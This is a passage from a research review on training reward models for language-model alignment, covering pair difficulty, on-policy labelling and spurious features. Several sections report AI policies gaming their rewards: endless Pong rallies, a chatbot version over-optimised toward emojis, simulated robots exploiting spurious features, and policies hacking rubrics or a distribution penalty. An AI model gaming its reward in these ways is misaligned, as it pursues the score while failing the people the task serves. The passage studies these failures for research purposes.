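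Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, especially with small base models, even when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. This is the strongest evidence for training on clear pairs, because the experimental design removes much of the confusion about what "difficult" means. But developers don't have access to the true reward, and the pairs with the widest gaps in estimated reward may include the estimate's worst errors.

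### Why the studies disagree

Qi and colleagues favoured pairs with small implicit gaps, the opposite of what Gao, Li and colleagues concluded from almost the same measure. Pairs with a lower signed implicit gap have higher validation loss, so Qi and colleagues kept the kind of pair that Selective DPO drops first, and this did not make their UltraFeedback policy worse. Part of the conflict may arise because the studies obtained their scores from different models and trained on very different numbers of pairs, but the definition of difficulty does not explain it.

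Differences in definition explain more of the other disagreements. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that the implicit reward gaps of a DPO policy correlated only weakly with the gaps assigned by an external reward model. For many pairs with a large implicit gap, the external model scored the rejected response much higher than the chosen one. Their method favours pairs where both gaps are large and agree with the label. Training on a tenth of UltraFeedback selected this way gave win rates 3 to 8 points higher than training on the full dataset.

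Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show how advice to choose large gaps and advice to choose small ones can both be right. At DPO's optimum, a policy's implicit gap equals the gap in the reward it is meant to learn. A pair therefore has the most left to teach when the external gap is wide and the policy's current gap is still narrow. They score each pair by

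|external gap| − |implicit gap|

and train on the highest-scoring pairs. With 40% of the data, this did better than selecting by either gap alone. The preferred pairs are close for the policy but clear for the judge, like the pairs with high information gain in active learning.

The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one pair, the reward model put a wrong answer 6.2 points ahead, while the policy put the correct one 5.5 points ahead. Subtracting signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so training would prioritize a bad label. Subtracting absolute values gives 0.7, below the average of 1.3. But the formula also gives a low score when the label is right and the policy is confidently wrong, so it may preserve a shortcut that the policy has already learned.

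Changing the minimum gap in rating usually also changes the amount of data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum from one to five, which reduced the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-corrected win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a minimum of three. The loss of data may have offset a benefit from clearer pairs, or neither may have had much effect.

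Results also depend on the training method. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that training with GRPO on the hardest tenth of examples produces the largest gains in reasoning. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal if all the sampled answers get the same score, and hard prompts keep producing a mixture of right and wrong answers for longer. Difficulty here is a property of the prompt, not of a pair of answers, so the result does not conflict with a preference for clear pairs.

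Most of the studies used DPO, so their findings may not carry over to a separate reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared DPO's implicit reward model with a separate one, using the same data, loss and underlying network. The implicit model relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalised worse. Pairs that DPO handles badly might therefore still be useful for training a separate reward model.

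### Imitating the better answer in a close pair

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three bands of difficulty, measured by the gap between the ratings that language models gave the two answers in each pair. They trained on 5,000 pairs from each band to keep the amount of data constant. DPO did best when trained on the pairs with the widest gaps and worst on those with the narrowest.

DPO training can make the preferred answer less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. When the answers are very similar, the updates can be unstable and lower the preferred answer's probability.

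MixDPO applies DPO to the clearer pairs first, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one. Llama-3-8B had a length-corrected win rate of 14.4% with MixDPO, compared with 9.4% with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 7.7% and 5.1%. In an ablation, imitating the preferred answers in the close pairs led to a higher length-corrected win rate than discarding those pairs.

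The benefit depends on the test prompts and the threshold. On Arena-Hard, another set of test prompts, the Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.4% for DPO. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5, so that imitation replaced DPO on about half the pairs, reduced the length-corrected win rate to 3.8%, close to the model's starting rate.

MixDPO's success also does not show that close comparisons are informative. If both answers are good, imitating either one is useful, so a wrong label does little harm. The method has no direct counterpart for a separate reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them.

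### How sampling sets the learned gaps

Developers can produce clear pairs by sampling more answers. They commonly draw N answers to a prompt, then label the best as preferred and either a random one or the worst as rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out which reward a model learns from these pairs, assuming a judge who always identifies the best answer.

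The result is simplest when the rejected answer is a separate random sample. If no single answer is common, the learned gap between answers A and B is approximately

(N − 1) × ln(F(A)/F(B))

where F is the share of sampled answers that are no better than the one in question. Take an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median. Their learned gap is 0.59 with N = 2 and 8.8 with N = 16.

The order of the answers is correct, but the gap between their scores depends on their ranks rather than on how much better one answer is. With N = 16, answers at the 99th and 90th percentiles have a learned gap of 1.4 whether they are nearly identical or very different in quality. This is a problem for optimisation because both the size and the order of the scores affect the policy.

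Larger N also narrows the range of comparisons. Best-against-random pairs increasingly compare the top answer with everything else, and best-against-worst pairs compare only the two extremes. Answers in the middle are rarely compared with each other. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the learned gaps grow in proportion to N, while a measure of how well the comparisons connect the answers can shrink exponentially.

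Which effect is larger depends on the number of labels. In a synthetic test, large N gave higher accuracy with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onwards N = 2 did at least as well. At 131,072 pairs, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. With real prompts and answers, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and small N never became more accurate than large N.

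That fourfold saving in pairs may not reduce labour. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons over four rounds, so 2,048 pairs would require about 30,700 judgements. A larger N saves labour only if annotators can pick the best of many answers quickly, as they perhaps can with images.

Developers can also choose which answers to sample. The formula widens the gap between two answers when more sampled answers fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, adding lower-scoring answers to the pool improved accuracy, while adding higher-scoring ones reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues explain that mediocre answers lie between harmful and acceptable ones, which is the range where the reward model has to tell answers apart.

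### Win rates and resistance to optimisation

The evidence for clear pairs consists mainly of scores at the end of training.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Training method | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Gap estimated by a reward model | Reward model, then PPO | Win rate after PPO |
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Validation loss | DPO | Win rate after one pass over the data |
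| Wibisono and colleagues | Gap under an oracle | Reward model, DPO, GRPO | Performance after training |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit gaps combined | DPO | Win rate after DPO |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference in ratings | DPO, then imitation | Win rate after training |
| Pukdee and colleagues | Number of answers sampled | Reward model | Accuracy on test pairs |

A reward model that produces a higher win rate after a fixed run may not withstand a longer one. For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the gold reward with the curve R = d(α − β ln d). If reward model A has α = 1.2 and β = 0.4, and reward model B has α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward at d = 3 is 2.3 with A and 2.2 with B, so a team that stopped there would choose A. At d = 10, it is 2.8 with A and 4.2 with B. At d = 20, B reaches its peak of 5.0, and A has lost its whole gain.

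Comparing reward models after a fixed number of training steps can also undervalue one that merely takes longer to improve a policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow to improve a policy if its scores for the policy's answers vary little. The scores of a reward model trained on close pairs may well vary this little. Its policy would then have changed less by the end of the run, and the win rate would not show whether more training could have taken it to a higher peak.

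Lin and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant of these to over-optimisation because it optimises policies against separate reward models trained on human labels. But they report win rates at the end of PPO, not gold reward as KL grows. Their results therefore support training on clear pairs for a run of roughly that length, and don't show which reward model would fail first if optimisation continued.

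A decisive experiment could reuse Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model set-up and vary the mix of pairs from entirely clear to entirely close, at a fixed budget of, say, 20,000 labels. The labels should be sampled using the Bradley-Terry formula, because a gold model that always picks the higher-scoring answer would remove the noise that makes it take more labels to learn from close pairs.

Every mix should contain the same answers. Otherwise, the clear pairs would bring in more bad answers, and the experiment would partly test coverage. With four answers ranked by gold score, researchers could pair first with third and second with fourth for wider gaps, or first with second and third with fourth for narrower ones. They would then rescale each reward model's scores to the same spread on the starting policy's answers and optimise well past the peak, using several random seeds.

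If clear pairs make a reward model more robust, its gold reward will peak higher and at a larger KL. If they only speed up optimisation, the curves of gold reward against KL will be nearly the same. If close pairs help a model learn distinctions that matter among good answers, the model trained only on clear pairs will do well early and fall behind later. Repeating the test with 2,000 and 200,000 labels would show whether the best mix shifts towards close pairs with more data, as Sorscher and colleagues found for hard examples in classification.

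## The case for labelling what the policy now produces

Most studies of clear and close pairs fix their data before optimisation begins. Some researchers care less about how difficult a pair is than about which model wrote it, because a policy's answers change as it trains. They think developers should keep sampling pairs from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain the reward model before optimising further. Answers from the policy being trained are called on-policy data, and answers from any other source are called off-policy data.

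### Endless rallies in Pong

The standard method has included labels on the policy's current behaviour from the start. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, labellers compared clips of the agent's recent play while the agent learned from the current reward model, and the reward model trained on all the labels so far. Labellers answered fewer questions per step as training went on, with the rate roughly halving each time the number of steps doubled. The early labels gave the agent a usable reward, and the later ones covered situations that it reached only as it improved.

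Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The labels in this test came from the game's own score, so mistaken judgements cannot explain the failure. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and hardly ever scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones, and the reward model probably learned only that losing points is bad.

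The same experiments also tested how to select pairs. The usual method trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as needed, and sent labellers the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called their measure a crude approximation, so a better selection method might have helped. But in these experiments, the timing of the labels seems to have mattered more than the choice of pairs.

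### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied repeated labelling to chatbots. Their reward models became less reliable at higher scores. They blamed a lack of data, because the models that wrote the labelled answers seldom wrote very good ones. Their remedy was a cycle that took roughly a week:

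1. Train the best policy they could against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to it and choose between two answers at each turn.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones, then train a new reward model and a new policy.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without fresh data, but the new policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. A controlled experiment removed both differences. It compared two policies, each trained with about 44,000 comparisons. For one policy, all the compared answers came from early models. For the other, the comparisons came in equal parts from early models, best-of-n sampling and policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

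This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters, since the number of labels was the same, but it does not separate the effect of newer answers from that of more varied ones. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less diverse. Bai and colleagues were worried about this, so they collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

Newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on answers from early models, 70% on answers from best-of-n and 67% on answers from trained policies. While Meta was building *Llama 2*, annotators likewise rated a growing share of pairs as near-ties as the model improved. A developer who labels the current policy's answers will therefore get more close comparisons without having to search for them.

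New labels help only if annotators answer a useful question. To collect data on harmful requests, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of its two answers. The data therefore contained little about what an excellent reply to such a request looks like. At one stage, many policies answered any sign of displeasure by recommending therapy. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Another week of labels collected in the same way would have done little to fix the problem. They planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead.

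Meta also collected labels in weekly batches. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers, so the *Llama 2* team gathered comparisons of its latest models' answers before each new round of tuning. It trained five successive versions this way. The team also kept public datasets of other models' answers in the reward model's training data. These datasets did no visible harm, and the team thought they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit.

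### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

A reward model can do little better than chance when judging a language model whose answers were not in its training data. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama. On pairs of answers from the model the developers wanted to improve, it matched human assessors' judgments only 56% of the time.

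*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It describes 15 generations of the model behind Meta's chatbots, which play invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the researchers collected conversations, had annotators compare answers, and retrained the reward model on all the data so far. The table shows how often successive reward models picked the annotators' choice in each batch of comparisons from late 2024.

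| Latest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on the next batch was between 55.7% and 61.9%, and rose above 72% once that batch was in the training data. When annotators judged answers during live conversations, the September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones, which is no better than guessing. Changes in the policy are probably not the only cause of the drop, because the prompts and the product also changed between batches.

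Frequent relabelling did not prevent over-optimisation between rounds. For version 12, the reward model scored the new policy's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In a seven-day test with real users, however, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The policy had also begun to use far more emojis. On conversations from internal testers, that rate was only 43.7%, which could have served as a warning.

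Nie and colleagues also compared two sets of prompts for reinforcement learning, starting from the same model. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations increased depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In these products a prompt includes the conversation so far, so the prompts also depend on the policy. This result is evidence for training on current situations, but it does not separately measure the value of current labels.

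### Updating the reward model at every step

Even a weekly cycle leaves the reward model fixed while a policy trains against it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, tried to close that gap with a method called R2M. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which are the internal activations that the policy computes as it processes an answer. Each training step works as follows:

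1. The policy gives several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them using both the text and the hidden states.
2. The policy trains on those scores.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, and a small part of the reward model trains on it.

R2M keeps the language model inside the reward model frozen, which limits the computation required. With a Llama-3-8B policy, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the layer that outputs the score, without hidden states, gave 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so they appear to contain useful information. On a summarisation task with a smaller policy, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

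R2M uses no new human judgements. It labels as "preferred" whichever answer the reward model already scored higher, so it can entrench a systematic error. If a reward model has learned to score long wrong answers above short correct ones, R2M will label the wrong answers as preferred and train on those labels.

Training a reward model on its own preferences also tends to widen the gaps between its scores, which strengthens optimisation. R2M's policies moved further from their starting point, and this may explain some of their higher win rate. Wider gaps cannot explain why the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. That improvement is real, but Huang, Xia and colleagues measured it on a standard dataset, not on the optimised policy's answers. R2M therefore adapts the reward model to the policy's answers, but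 the model's scores may not match what people would think of those answers.

### Why errors among the top-scoring answers matter most

Labelling the optimised policy's answers makes sense only if mistakes about them do more damage than mistakes about ordinary answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model to calculate how much more damage they do.

They assume that the true rewards of the starting policy's answers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. An answer's true reward is therefore the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats, and a policy's average true reward is its win rate against the starting policy. The reward model turns a true reward r* into a score u = f(r*). A perfect reward model has f(r*) = r*, and any other f represents errors. The scores must also be uniform between 0 and 1, so errors can change the order of the answers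 but not the overall distribution of scores.

As usual with a KL penalty, an answer with score u gets a weight of e^(u/λ). Adding up these weights gives

∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du = λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)

and the optimised policy's expected true reward is therefore

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)]

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer with score u. The KL divergence depends only on λ, because every permitted f produces the same spread of scores. This makes it possible to compare different errors at exactly the same amount of optimisation.

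With λ = 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.65, about the same as for best-of-4 sampling. The optimised policy gives answers from the top tenth of scores about 40% of the time and from the bottom tenth about 0.4% of the time. Reversing the order of answers within the top tenth lowers true reward 90 times as much as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

The formula gives these expected true rewards for four reward models. The starting policy's is 0.5.

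| λ | KL | No errors | Worst tenth in reverse order | Best tenth in reverse order | Worst 1% scored above all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.779 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.368 |

Errors among the worst answers hardly matter at any level of optimisation. Errors among the best matter more, but if the reward model only reverses their order, the policy still ends up giving answers better than 90% of the original ones. The damage is far greater when a few terrible answers get the highest scores. True reward then rises to about 0.82 before falling below its starting level, much as in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment.

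The exponential in the formula depends on an answer's score, not its true quality. A terrible answer can therefore ruin the policy if it scores high, whereas an excellent answer with a low score is a missed opportunity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking high-quality answers accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning. This holds in their examples because misjudged bad answers never score above the good ones. A developer who compares only excellent answers would not find out whether bad ones score higher.

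Some optimisation is also needed before accuracy at the top improves the results. Suppose a reward model ranks the best tenth of answers correctly and the rest in reverse. At λ = 0.2, the expected true reward is 0.49, slightly worse than with no training, because most of the policy's answers still come from the nine tenths ranked in reverse. At λ = 0.02, it is 0.974, close to the 0.980 achieved with a perfect reward model.

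### What the assumption about scores leaves out

The theorem depends on the assumption that the scores have the same distribution as the true rewards. Under this assumption, optimisation can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1/λ. At λ = 0.2, no answer can become more than about five times as likely as before, so an answer that the starting policy gives once in a million times stays very rare.

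Real reward models have no such limit unless developers impose one. Suppose one answer in a million is worthless but gets a score of 4, while every other answer gets a correct score between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the optimised policy gives the worthless answer 94% of the time, and its average true reward falls to about 0.05. The theorem's limit therefore excludes the failure that Zhu and colleagues described, in which a single wrong label gives a rare option an enormous score.

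A developer can make the assumption hold by replacing each score with its rank among the starting policy's answers. This caps the influence of outliers, but ranks do not show how much better one answer is than another, a drawback they share with the best-of-N labels that Pukdee and colleagues studied.

The simplified model also gives equally good answers equal scores, so it leaves out reward models that give a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers. That restriction is easier to drop, because the formula still works if f⁻¹(u) stands for the average true reward of all answers with score u.

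### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

The starting policy rarely writes excellent answers, so sampling from it is an inefficient way to learn what distinguishes them. Answers from stronger models are easy to get, but a reward model trained on them may learn superficial features of those models' style. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such answers to 5,000 from the policy itself, an ordinary reward model became no better at guiding the policy. Other projects have succeeded with off-policy answers, but they used up to 20 million.

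Zhang and colleagues scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, each list written for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the first rubric from the prompt alone. It then compared two strong answers and added or changed criteria to distinguish them. For a prompt about a patient with serious symptoms, two answers tied until a new criterion required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The full method repeats this comparison with the two answers that score highest under the latest rubric.

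The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the trained policy's win rate against a stronger version of the same model, as judged by GPT-4.1. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several strong models supplied the answers for the last row. The two columns on the right show how often the rubrics agreed with the judge on pairs from a stronger and a weaker model.

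| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement, stronger answers | Agreement, weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

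Ties counted as errors, so rubrics with agreement below 50% were not necessarily worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained with the first rubric or a single refinement peaked early and then got worse. With four diverse pairs, the decline came much later. The experiment is therefore more informative about over-optimisation than a win rate after a fixed run would be.

The comparison between one good and one great pair fits the theory best. Compared with the good pair, the great pair improved agreement more on stronger answers and less on weaker ones, and it led to a better policy. The last two rows fit less well. Diverse pairs improved the health policy by three points although agreement on stronger answers fell slightly, so accuracy on those answers may not be the whole explanation. Policies can also hack rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which suits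 a test of over-optimisation but gives little evidence of whether people would agree.

The results support the claim that a developer should concentrate on high-scoring answers, but the refinements used none of the policy's own answers. Labelling what the policy now produces is one way to reach high-scoring answers, and it also finds bad answers that score high. A stronger model would be unlikely to write the worthless answers that a particular reward model overrates.

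### When the data follow one policy too closely

Labels collected on a policy's current outputs can also become narrow. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model alongside one agent, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent often did much worse than the first, even though the labels came from the true reward.

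One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. The researchers trained the first agent for a total of one to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the first agent ran better but the new agent ran worse. Most of the labelled clips showed good running when the first agent trained for eight million steps, but they covered the whole range from bad to good when it trained for one million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the longer runs gave the reward model too little data on the transition from bad to good running to train a new agent from scratch.

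The first agent did not have this problem because it had trained on a series of reward models. Training on the earlier versions had already eliminated its beginner's mistakes, so the final version did not need to score those mistakes correctly. Good performance by the policy that trained alongside a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is sound.

Another environment had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first agents mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outer room, and some reward models scored parts of that room too high. Some new agents then did substantially worse than the first ones and earned almost no reward. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. But giving the first agent more training did not significantly increase failures in simple environments like this one, so the HalfCheetah trend may not generalize.

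Language models start from fluent text rather than random movements, so the gap between the starting policy and the trained one is smaller. But developers reuse reward models on new policies. At Meta, Nie and colleagues started training their chat models from the original Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so a reward model trained only on the latest version's answers might have been unreliable early in training. For example, if the latest policy no longer makes factual errors, labels on its answers contain no information about how bad such errors are.

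Keeping old comparisons is a simple protection, and the teams at Anthropic and Meta all did so. In Nie and colleagues' table, the December reward model was at least as accurate on the September batch as the September model had been. Keeping old answers also helped the *Llama 2* team train the policy. Its third version was trained only on the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely solved the problem.

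Even data from a long series of policies may have gaps. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two human-written answers to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted not knowing, and the other gave a polished explanation with false details, including the claim that a candidate needs at least 250 electors. The reward models strongly preferred the false one. The researchers suggest this happened because language models had written all the training answers.

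### Cost and delay

Christiano and colleagues could afford to collect labels throughout training. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Comparing chatbot answers takes longer. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2*, averaging about 800 tokens each. Even at one minute each, they would take roughly 23,600 hours. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming, and Zhang and colleagues look for alternatives for the same reason.

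Later rounds may also need more labels to settle each comparison. The accuracy of Anthropic's reward model dropped from 74% to 67%. These figures don't measure how often annotators agreed, but if annotators split in the same proportions, establishing which of two answers most of them preferred would take about twice as many labels at 67% as at 74%.

One way to save money is to pay for only one label per training pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on all pairs with one randomly chosen label each. The two models were almost equally accurate on unanimous test pairs, at 70.9% and 71.0%. The extra labels were still valuable for testing, because when the test used a single random label per pair, neither trained model was much better than the untrained one. The annotators judged how engaging each answer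 was, and Nie and colleagues caution that questions of fact may need stricter agreement.

Delay is harder to remove, because people can only judge answers the policy has already given, and the policy can change a lot before their labels arrive. After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the win rate predicted by the reward model below 65% in each round, and ideally at about 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement improved again.

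## The case for separating quality from features that accompany it

A reward model trained on fresh labels can still learn the wrong reason for a preference. Suppose annotators compare the current policy's answers every week, and the pairs range from near-ties to complete mismatches. If the better answer is nearly always the longer one, the reward model can still learn to score length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it accompanies quality in the data but does not make an answer good. Some researchers therefore care more about whether such features vary independently of quality than about how difficult the pairs are or which model wrote them.

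### Robots that learned the wrong feature

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem, and it used simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program labelled pairs of runs using the true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. To get runs of varying quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Pairing each of 324 runs with every other gave 52,326 comparisons, some clear and some close.

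The reward models correctly ordered 92.8% to 96.6% of unseen pairs in Itch Scratching and Reacher, and 97.6% in Feeding. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward used in training | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Learned | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| Reacher | True | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
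| Feeding | Learned | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| Feeding | True | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | Learned | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| Itch Scratching | True | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so the reward model was at fault rather than the optimiser. The Reacher arm folded up and spun far faster than in any of the training data, where faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward. In Feeding, most training runs approached the mouth from the front, so "further forward" predicted the labels about as well as "closer to the mouth". The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Nobody had deliberately introduced these correlations, unlike the one in the Confusing Minigrid tasks.

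Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features, meaning inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. In Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the reward model's error was in how reward varies with the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

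One simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry formula and mislabelled about 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on these noisy labels were at least as accurate on unseen pairs as those trained on perfect labels, but produced far worse policies.

More data helped in some tasks. With perfect labels, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% with 780 pairs to 60% with 52,326, but it never exceeded 10% in Reacher or 2% in Itch Scratching. Labelling the current policy's runs over 50 rounds did not solve the problem either, although Tien and colleagues call that test preliminary. A penalty for leaving the training distribution also failed, because the policy exploited errors in the network that estimated its distance from that distribution. Adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the spot did help in Itch Scratching. The results show that varied data and accurate labels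 can be insufficient, but not how often they are for language models, because these reward models were small networks trained from scratch.

### Length bias

Length is the best-known spurious feature in reward models for language. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, examined a collection of 700,000 preference pairs and found that the preferred answer was longer in about 60% of them. This imbalance remained even though the collection's compilers had already removed pairs whose answers had similar scores. Some of it may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes similar biases towards exclamation marks, bold text and answers with many paragraphs.

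Corrections for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where a writer can shorten or pad an answer without changing whether it is correct. An older reward model gave padded answers higher scores, while leading recent ones could give them lower scores. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers. A sensible aim is therefore that neither padding nor brevity should raise a wrong answer's score above a correct one's.

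### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues' method, robust reward model training or RRM, creates new pairs without writing any new text:

1. For each prompt, take its own two answers and borrow two answers from each of two other prompts, chosen at random.
2. Keep the annotators' label for the prompt's own two answers.
3. When one of its own answers meets a borrowed answer, label its own answer as preferred.
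4. When two borrowed answers meet, label the pair a tie.

Six answers form 15 pairs: the original pair, eight that compare one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and six ties. Borrowed answers keep their length and formatting. On average, a prompt's own answer is longer than a borrowed one half the time, so the longer answer wins only about 51% of the nine pairs with a winner, down from 60%. The ties help differently, because a long preferred answer and a short rejected one from the same prompt can be paired again under an unrelated prompt, where the longer answer has no advantage.

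Many of these pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. The researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This left about 1.7 million pairs to add to the original 700,000.

They then used each reward model for best-of-n sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4's answers as the opponent.

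| Reward model | n | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| RRM | 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |

Going from 8 to 64 samples raised the length-corrected win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary model. Extra optimisation therefore helped more with RRM, although its lead in raw win rate was only about 5 points at 64 samples. Neither win rate fell, and best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only about 3.2, so this experiment did not reach over-optimisation.

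In another test, the researchers planted a spurious feature by adding a stock opening phrase to a tenth of the preferred answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to some of the policy's answers at random. Best-of-n sampling with the ordinary reward model favoured answers with the phrase, but RRM was less affected.

On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The labelling rules may be partly responsible for such losses. They treat even a rejected answer as acceptable, so a wrong or harmful answer to the right question ranks above a sound answer to another question. The method also treats a feature as spurious only if it does not depend on the prompt. Agreeing with the user's opinion does depend on the prompt, so training on answers borrowed from other prompts does little to stop a reward model from rewarding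 it.

### Changing one cause of quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, write new answers instead of only rearranging old ones. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model names the causes of quality for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
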